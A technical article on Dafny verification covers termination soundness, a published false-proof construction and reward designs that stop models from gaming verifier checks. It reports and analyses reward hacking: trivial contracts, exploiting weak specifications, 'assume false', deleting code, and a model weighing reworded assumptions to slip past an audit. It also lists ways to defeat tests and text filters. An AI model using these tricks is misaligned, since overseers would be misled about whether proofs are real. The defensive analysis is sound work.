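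A lemma is a ghost method that states and proves a fact. Calling it makes the fact available at that point in another proof. A lemma may call itself, which is how Dafny programmers write proofs by induction:

```dafny
lemma Gap(a: array<int>, i: int)
  requires StrictlySorted(a) && 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures a[0] + i <= a[i]
{
  if i > 0 {
    Gap(a, i - 1);
  }
}
```

The lemma states that the element at position `i` exceeds the first by at least `i`. The recursive call provides the same fact for position `i - 1`, and strict order adds at least 1. This is a real proof because the argument falls until it reaches zero. A circular lemma has no such end:

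```dafny
lemma Anything()
  ensures false
{
  Anything();
}
```

After the inner call, Dafny would assume the postcondition `false`, which is what the lemma has to prove. The termination check rejects the lemma because nothing decreases. Without that check, `Anything(); return 7;` would verify as the body of Search.

If `Anything` were a compiled method, the same reasoning could not produce a wrong answer, because the endless recursion would keep execution from reaching `return 7`. But the compiler erases lemma calls, so the compiled `Search` would skip `Anything` and return 7. When ghost code is allowed to run forever, a termination defect can therefore make a program return a wrong answer, as well as keep it from returning at all.

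A termination proof depends on the order used to compare a measure's values, as well as on the measure itself. Why3, another verification platform, lets users supply their own order. *Variants and soundness guarantees*, an issue on Why3's tracker, describes a function that only calls itself and has the postcondition `false`. Why3 proves `false` when the function is given an order in which every value is smaller than every other value and than itself. The issue suggests excluding custom orders from the soundness guarantee or requiring a proof that they are well-founded. Dafny avoids this problem by fixing the order for each type, so programmers can choose only the measure.

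### A false proof through a function value

Dafny's rules work only if it detects every possible recursion. Furniss (2022), in *Proving False in Object-Oriented Verification Programs by Exploiting Non-Termination*, showed that version 3.8.0 could miss one. Furniss first proved `false` in Gobra by assigning the result of an endlessly recursive function to a ghost variable. A similar technique worked in KeY, a verifier for Java, but it needed two methods that call each other, because KeY detected a method that relied directly on its own contract. Proving `false` was harder in Dafny than in Gobra or KeY.

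The Dafny construction, which Furniss credits to Marco Servetto and Isaac Oscar Gariano, looks like this with different names:

```dafny
trait Impossible {
  function method Get(): int
    ensures false
}

class Knot {
  const f: Knot -> Impossible
  constructor() {
    f := (k: Knot) => k.f(k);
  }
}

method ProveFalse()
  ensures false
{
  var k := new Knot();
  ghost var x := k.f(k).Get();
}
```

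As in Rust, a trait is an interface, and `function method` is the older syntax for a function that compiled code can call. The false proof takes five steps:

1. No class can implement `Get`, because no function body can establish `false`. An object of type `Impossible` should therefore never exist.
2. Each `Knot` stores a function `f`, whose type guarantees that it turns any `Knot` into an `Impossible`.
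3. The stored function takes a `Knot` and applies that object's own `f` to the object. Evaluating `k.f(k)` therefore leads straight back to `k.f(k)`, forever.
4. Dafny does not notice the recursion. It relies on the function's type and assumes that `k.f(k)` produces an `Impossible`. Calling `Get` on that object then gives it `false`.
5. The compiler erases the ghost variable `x` and the expression that computes it, so `ProveFalse` returns normally.

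Any routine that calls `ProveFalse` can then prove anything. In that version, a Search that calls it and returns 7 would have verified, and would actually have returned 7 when run. A reviewer looking for `decreases *` would not find it in the program.

Dafny did not detect the recursion because no routine calls itself by name. Furniss reports that Dafny did reject two more direct versions, one that put the same function in the field's declaration and one that wrote `this.f(k)` in the constructor. The gap was specific to a function value that calls itself through an object.

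Dafny's developers do not appear to have announced a fix. Dafny's *RELEASE NOTES* for versions 3.8.1 to 4.8.1 and Dafny's *Releases* up to version 4.11.0, from August 2025, list many soundness fixes, but none of them mentions this construction. The closest fix, in version 4.9.1, stopped the verifier from assuming properties of `this` too early in a constructor. It may be unrelated, since the stored function uses only its parameter `k`. A fix could also have come with some other change, so the program would have to be run in a current version to see whether Dafny still accepts it.

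If Dafny still accepts it, the flag for contradictory assumptions should produce a warning, because `Get` supplies `false`, which is enough for the proof on its own. Dafny did not have that flag in 2022.

The verified tools that Nezamabadi and colleagues built avoid the problem differently. Their subset of Dafny has no objects or function values, so nobody could write the construction in it. Nezamabadi and colleagues also proved their method for generating verification conditions sound. As they note, Dafny's own verifier and compiler have no such proof, and researchers have found soundness bugs in both.

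### What total correctness leaves out

A termination proof shows that a program finishes in a finite number of steps, not that it finishes soon. Dafny immediately accepts a loop that counts from 0 to 2⁶⁴ because its termination measure is obvious, but at a billion iterations per second the loop would take about 585 years.

Some terminating programs have no time bound in terms of their input. In an example from the Dafny manual, a method `Outer` receives a number x, picks an arbitrary non-negative number y, and calls `Inner`. `Inner` counts y down to zero and then calls `Outer` on x − 1. The termination measure is the pair (x, y). Each new call to `Outer` can pick a larger y, but x is smaller, so the recursion must end. No formula in x limits the number of steps, because y can be any non-negative number.

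The contract of Search has no time limit either. A linear search meets it, although it may examine every element where a binary search would examine only a few. If speed matters, the author can count the iterations in a ghost variable `steps` and put a limit on it in the postcondition. For binary search, the invariant

```dafny
  invariant steps + (hi - lo) <= a.Length
```

proves that the loop runs at most once per element. A logarithmic limit needs a stronger invariant, which states that each iteration at least halves the range.

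A termination proof also assumes that the computer has enough memory. Hoare listed limits on storage and running time alongside infinite loops as reasons a program might fail to finish, but Dafny's check covers only loops and recursion. A recursive method can have a valid measure and still crash because each unfinished call takes up stack space. The verified compiler by Nezamabadi and colleagues turns loops into a form of recursion that doesn't use up the stack, but this does not protect recursive methods in general. Dafny 4.11.0 added a parser library whose parsers all come with termination proofs, and the library also provides versions that avoid stack overflow.

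### Programs that should run forever

Termination is the wrong requirement for programs that are supposed to keep running, such as web servers and programs that process a continuous stream of data. Dafny's documentation gives stream processing as a reason to use `decreases *`. It also mentions loops that nobody has proved terminate. Its example is a loop that repeatedly replaces a number n with n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. This loop stops on every input only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

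A server that answers searches could look like this:

```dafny
method Serve(a: array<int>)
  requires StrictlySorted(a)
  ensures false
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  {
    var key := NextRequest();
    var pos := Search(a, key);
    Reply(a, key, pos);
  }
}
```

The postcondition `false` is accurate because `Serve` never returns, but it doesn't constrain what the server does. Useful requirements have to apply while the loop is running. For example, `Reply` could have a precondition that repeats the two `ensures` clauses of `Search`. Dafny would then have to prove that each answer is correct before the server sends it. If the order of the answers matters, the program can keep ghost lists of requests and replies, with a loop invariant that relates them.

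This still permits a server that accepts a request and never replies. To rule that out, `Search` must keep its termination proof. But `Serve` is already marked `decreases *`, so Dafny would report no error if somebody later added the same mark to `Search`. Moving the search and the reply into a separate method without the mark prevents this, because Dafny would then report an error in that method if `Search` gained the mark, while the outer loop could still run forever.

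## Which checks and reward rules close which gap

A short test can expose all three defects if Dafny verifies it instead of running it. The test below calls Search on a small array and asserts what should be true afterwards.

```dafny
method TestSearch() {
  var a := new int[] [1, 3, 5];
  var r := Search(a, 3);
  assert a[0] == 1 && a[1] == 3 && a[2] == 5;
  assert r == 1;
}
```

Dafny checks `TestSearch` using only the contract of `Search`, not its body. The original contract should pass because it has no `modifies` clause, so the array keeps its contents and 1 is the only position where `Search` could have found 3.

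Adding the clause that requires a repeated value makes Dafny report an error at the call, as it would with any other array. The assertions after the call produce no further errors because Dafny reports a failed precondition once and then assumes it.

If the contract instead has `modifies a` and no frame condition, the call passes, but Dafny can no longer prove what the array contains, so it rejects the assertion about the elements. The assertion about the result alone would not always catch the missing frame condition, because a contract with `old` in its postcondition guarantees the result 1 but still lets `Search` fill the array with zeros.

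If `Search` is marked `decreases *`, Dafny rejects a call to it from `TestSearch` unless `TestSearch` is marked the same way. If the test lacks the mark, a reviewer therefore knows that no verified routine it calls, directly or indirectly, has opted out of the termination check.

A model could defeat the test by editing it to remove errors. It could copy the contradictory clauses into a `requires` clause on `TestSearch`, add `decreases *`, or replace `assert` with `expect`, whose condition Dafny assumes during verification. Someone should therefore finalize the test before the model starts and reject any change to it.

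### Limits of a verified caller

The test covers only the inputs its author chose. A contract with the extra clause `requires a.Length < 4` passes `TestSearch`, although it excludes nearly every array anyone would want to search. A test with a longer array would expose that clause, but no finite set of tests can catch every over-strict precondition.

Dafny may also reject a true assertion. In `TestSearch`, the assertion about the elements comes first partly because it mentions `a[1]`, which the solver needs to rule out a negative result. With `assert r == 1` alone, Dafny might reject a good contract. Adding facts about the input as extra assertions is safe because Dafny has to prove those too.

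Trusted declarations need a further check because if an external routine has a contradictory postcondition, every assertion after the call verifies, as happened with `CallFind`. A second copy of the test that ends in `assert false` can detect this. Dafny should reject that assertion. If Dafny accepts it, the postcondition is contradictory for that input.

In Verus, a similar test works for preconditions and frames but not for termination. Verus normally requires a `decreases` clause on a loop in executable code. The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` removes this requirement for one function, and that function's callers do not need the attribute. A verified Rust test without the attribute can therefore call a search that never returns, so a reviewer has to check every function the test reaches for the attribute.

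### Verified tests on 110 programs

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, used such tests on 110 Dafny programs. They removed every contract and proof hint but kept the code, the comments and test methods whose assertions Dafny had to prove. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then worked in parallel to write the missing parts, using Dafny's error messages to guide each new attempt.

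Within eight attempts, the models produced a version that Dafny accepted, tests included, for 108 of the 110 programs (98.2%). They failed on modular exponentiation and prime factorization, whose manual proofs need four and ten lemmas respectively. Without error messages, five independent attempts solved only 57.3% of the programs.

To see what the tests contributed, the researchers examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In seven of them, the method's body verified and only the tests failed, so verification without tests would have accepted all seven. One was a linear search whose contract specified what −1 and non-negative results mean, but also allowed other negative results, such as −5, without giving them a meaning. As a result, none of its test assertions verified.

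The researchers attribute all seven cases to weak or missing postconditions. A contradictory precondition would also have produced a verified body and a failed test, so the sample apparently contained none. That is mild evidence that models rarely write contradictory preconditions when they can see a test that calls the method, but it is little evidence of what they do without such a test.

Faria and colleagues compared the finished preconditions and postconditions for all 110 programs with expert versions and judged 106 of them (96.4%) logically equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong because it required the first matching position when the task allowed any. None had a precondition that was too strong.

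Ordinary tests tend to miss a weak precondition, because a weak precondition accepts every valid call. Faria and colleagues therefore added negative tests, which are statements that Dafny should reject, such as a binary search of the unsorted array [2, 1]. If Dafny accepts one, the contract is wrong. With these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

The tests can also catch some wide frames. The binary search test in the study makes three calls on the same array, so an unnecessary `modifies a` would cause an error at the second call. Sorting tests check the whole final array, so a contract that left some elements unspecified would fail. The study does not count frame errors separately.

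True assertions caused substantial difficulty, and 56% of the programs needed hints beyond contracts and loop invariants, especially in the test code. The coefficients of a fitted statistical model of success imply that each extra hint in the manual solution lowered the odds of success by about 44%, with the length of the code and annotations held fixed.

In their prompt, Faria and colleagues also told the models not to use `assume` or `decreases *` and not to delete test assertions. They still recommend that a person inspect the results for such shortcuts.

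### When passing the verifier earns a reward

A worthless proof does more damage when it becomes a training example. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether Dafny accepts the program, an empty contract that verifies scores higher than a serious one whose proof fails.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, designed a reward to deal with this. Their models receive a finished Dafny method and have to write its contract and proof hints. An attempt earns points in four stages:

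| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The contract rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50 |

The last stage uses tests that the researchers call spectests. Each spectest runs the method on an input, replaces the output with a wrong one, and checks whether the contract rejects it. For example, a method that finds the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] returns 5, and a spectest might change this to 100. The points are proportional to the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. Building 58,256 spectests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in fees for the language models that helped write them.

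A contract rejects a pair of input x and output y only if the following implication is false:

**Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)**

A contradictory precondition makes the implication true for every pair, so the contract rejects nothing and earns no points in the last stage. An over-strict precondition loses some of the points. For example, the method that finds the largest element returns −1 for an empty array, but a contract that requires a non-empty array cannot reject a wrong output for that case.

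The spectests do not remove the incentive to cheat, however. A contradictory contract that verifies still collects 0.50 from the first three stages, while a serious contract that compiles but does not verify gets 0.20. Huang and colleagues sample eight attempts at each program and compare each score with the rest of its group:

**advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Suppose seven serious attempts score 0.20 and one contradictory contract scores 0.50. With the population standard deviation, the contradictory contract gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 would produce the same advantages.

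Huang and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to trivial contracts, such as `requires false` and `ensures true`. They explain that a model might otherwise settle on such contracts and need many updates to find informative ones again. In the group above, a zero would reverse the signs, so training would discourage the trivial contract and slightly encourage the seven serious attempts. Any attempt that contains an `assume` statement or changes the method's code also scores zero.

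To measure what the stages contribute, the researchers removed them one at a time from the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested the results on 232 long programs that they had not used in training:

| Training | Programs verified | Spectests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| No points for spectests | Less than 4.4% | 19.1% |
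| No points for verification | Less than 1.7% | 29.4% |

The last row shows the opposite failure, where the model learned to write contracts that rule out many outputs but that Dafny cannot prove. The extreme case would be `ensures false`, which rejects every spectest but cannot be satisfied by any method that returns. The reward needs the verification stage to prevent this.

Huang and colleagues did not test training without the zero scores, so the study does not show how often a model would have learned to write `requires false`. The spectests change only a method's return value and do not check the final contents of an array, so an unnecessary `modifies a` carries no penalty. The published rules do not mention `decreases *`.

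The spectests also treat the given code as correct, so if the method has a bug, the highest-scoring contract is one that describes the bug accurately.

### When the given contract is weak

In other training set-ups, the model receives a contract and writes the code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, shows that a model can then exploit weaknesses it did not create. The reward was 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 if the model changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or used certain shortcuts.

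Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average reward on unseen problems from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of its programs must have verified at that peak. But some of the contracts were very weak. The contract for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model learned to return 0.

Another contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)` and included that function's definition. The model just called the function. That answer is correct, but it harms training by rewarding the model for copying a name from the contract.

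The thesis examines logged outputs for only five problems, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from such cases. As a remedy for weak contracts, Claude Opus 4.5 rated a wider set of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new run on that set, the average reward on unseen problems peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The new tasks came from more sources and were harder by design, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure the effect of weak contracts.

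The same thing would happen if a contract given to the model had a contradictory precondition. Every program would verify, so the model would earn full reward for `return 7` without changing any of the contract's clauses.

### Fixing the contract in advance

Rules against changing the contract predate this research on training. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked models to restore the missing invariants and assertions in 782 Dafny programs. An answer counted only if it verified, kept every `requires` and `ensures` clause, and contained neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`, an attribute that makes Dafny skip a proof. When they put `assume false` at the top of a binary search that lacked its invariants, Dafny reported no errors.

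These rules leave loopholes because they do not name `modifies` clauses or `decreases *`, and other assumptions can make a proof pass just as `assume false` does. The May 2026 thesis's definition of success also protects any termination and frame clauses supplied with a task, but the check in its first training run compared only preconditions and postconditions.

The system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the contract before the model starts and audits every submission. The audit extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it with the original, including the termination measures. It also looks for unproved assumptions, axioms and instructions to skip verification, ignoring only those already in the task. A submission that fails the audit is rejected even if Dafny verifies it.

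The score also gives credit for partial proofs. Before the model starts, the system counts the task's proof obligations in each category, such as postconditions and array bounds. A submission earns a weighted share Ω, between 0 and 1, for the obligations it proves. Because the counts are fixed, the model cannot raise its share by adding easy obligations such as the loop invariant `true`. The system then adds 2 points for an honest full proof, subtracts 1 for an altered contract, and subtracts 3 for a bypassed proof.

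| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof, contract intact | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, contract intact | 0 to 1 |
| Contract altered, even if Dafny accepts the program | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof bypassed | −2 or less |

In one logged attempt, the model had to supply loop invariants for a method that collects the even numbers in an array. A partial proof that kept the method and its contract scored 0.6. The model then submitted a program without either. Dafny accepted it, presumably because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit lowered the score to −0.6. On the next try, the model restored everything, added the missing invariant and scored 3.

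Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write code and proofs for DafnyBench contracts. With a reward that gave partial credit, its success rate on unseen programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5% at its best checkpoint. With a reward of 1 for an honest full proof and 0 for anything else, it reached 71.0%. Both rewards required an honest proof, so the comparison shows the value of partial credit, not the audit. When all the attempts in a group fail, an all-or-nothing reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from them.

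The audit figures are more relevant to the three defects. At the start of training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size and task. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to almost zero. Many of the early failures may have been careless edits rather than attempts to cheat, but a verifier alone would not have caught either.

It is less clear whether the audit covers frames. Ma and colleagues say that any added or altered clause fails, but they list preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations as what the audit compares, and not `modifies` clauses. Anyone who reuses the method should make sure that adding `modifies a` counts as a change. A check that covers only existing clauses would miss it, because the original Search has no frame clause.

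A fixed contract can be defective. One DafnyBench task includes a method `q` that takes x and y, requires y − x > 2, and must return a number z with x < z² < y. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model noticed this and wrote `assume false` as the body. Dafny accepted the program with every obligation proved, and the audit gave it −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption, `assume x < z*z < y`, might get past the check.

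If the rules allow `decreases *`, a legitimate-looking loop could satisfy that contract by trying z = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found a suitable square. For 4 and 8 the loop would run forever, and Dafny would accept it as partially correct. Only the termination check prevents this, so allowing the opt-out would make an impossible contract easy to satisfy.

It therefore makes sense to run verified tests on a contract before fixing it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a related tool for tasks in ordinary code. The tool has a model translate a task's description and its tests separately into Lean, then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, it detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1%. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 proofs rested on faithful translations. The tool handles only input and output values, so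 it would not detect a missing frame condition or a program whose only fault is that it never terminates.

### Matching safeguards to defects

The simplest safeguard is a search for forbidden text. A filter for `requires false` finds those words and nothing else. It would accept this contract:

```dafny
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires StrictlySorted(a)
  requires a[0] > a[a.Length - 1]
```

The array `[9, 2]` satisfies the last clause and `[1, 3, 5]` satisfies the other two, but no array satisfies all three, because the first element of a strictly ascending array cannot exceed the last. Checking the clauses one at a time would therefore miss the contradiction. With `>=` in place of `>`, the precondition would be over-strict rather than contradictory, since only arrays with exactly one element would satisfy it.

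Huang and colleagues do not explain how they recognize a trivial contract. If they do it by searching for text, a model could add these clauses, verify any method that takes this array as input, and receive 0.50 points. Their system already runs each method on several inputs, so it could also evaluate the precondition on those inputs and give zero to a contract that accepts none of them. `TestSearch` also exposes the problem, because Dafny cannot prove that 1 is greater than 5.

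Text filters work better for termination, because opting out of the proof requires a particular phrase. In Dafny, a search for `decreases *` finds every opt-out in code that has a body. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Contradictory precondition | Missing frame condition | Unproved termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Finds `requires false`, misses clauses that clash only jointly | Can flag a new `modifies` clause, but not a missing condition | Finds known opt-outs |
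| Warnings from unsatisfiable cores | Finds many, but misses some | No | Only if the endless loop makes later code unreachable |
| Spectests | Give no credit for it, but do not reject the program | No | No |
| Fixed contract | Stops the model from adding one, keeps any already there | Stops a wider frame if the comparison includes `modifies` | Stops an opt-out if the comparison includes `decreases` |
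| Verified caller | Finds all of them, and over-strict ones that exclude a tested input | Finds it if the test asserts what must stay the same | In Dafny, the caller needs the same mark; in Verus, it does not |
| Ban on termination opt-outs | No | No | Works for Dafny code with a body; in Verus, the ban must cover every function called |
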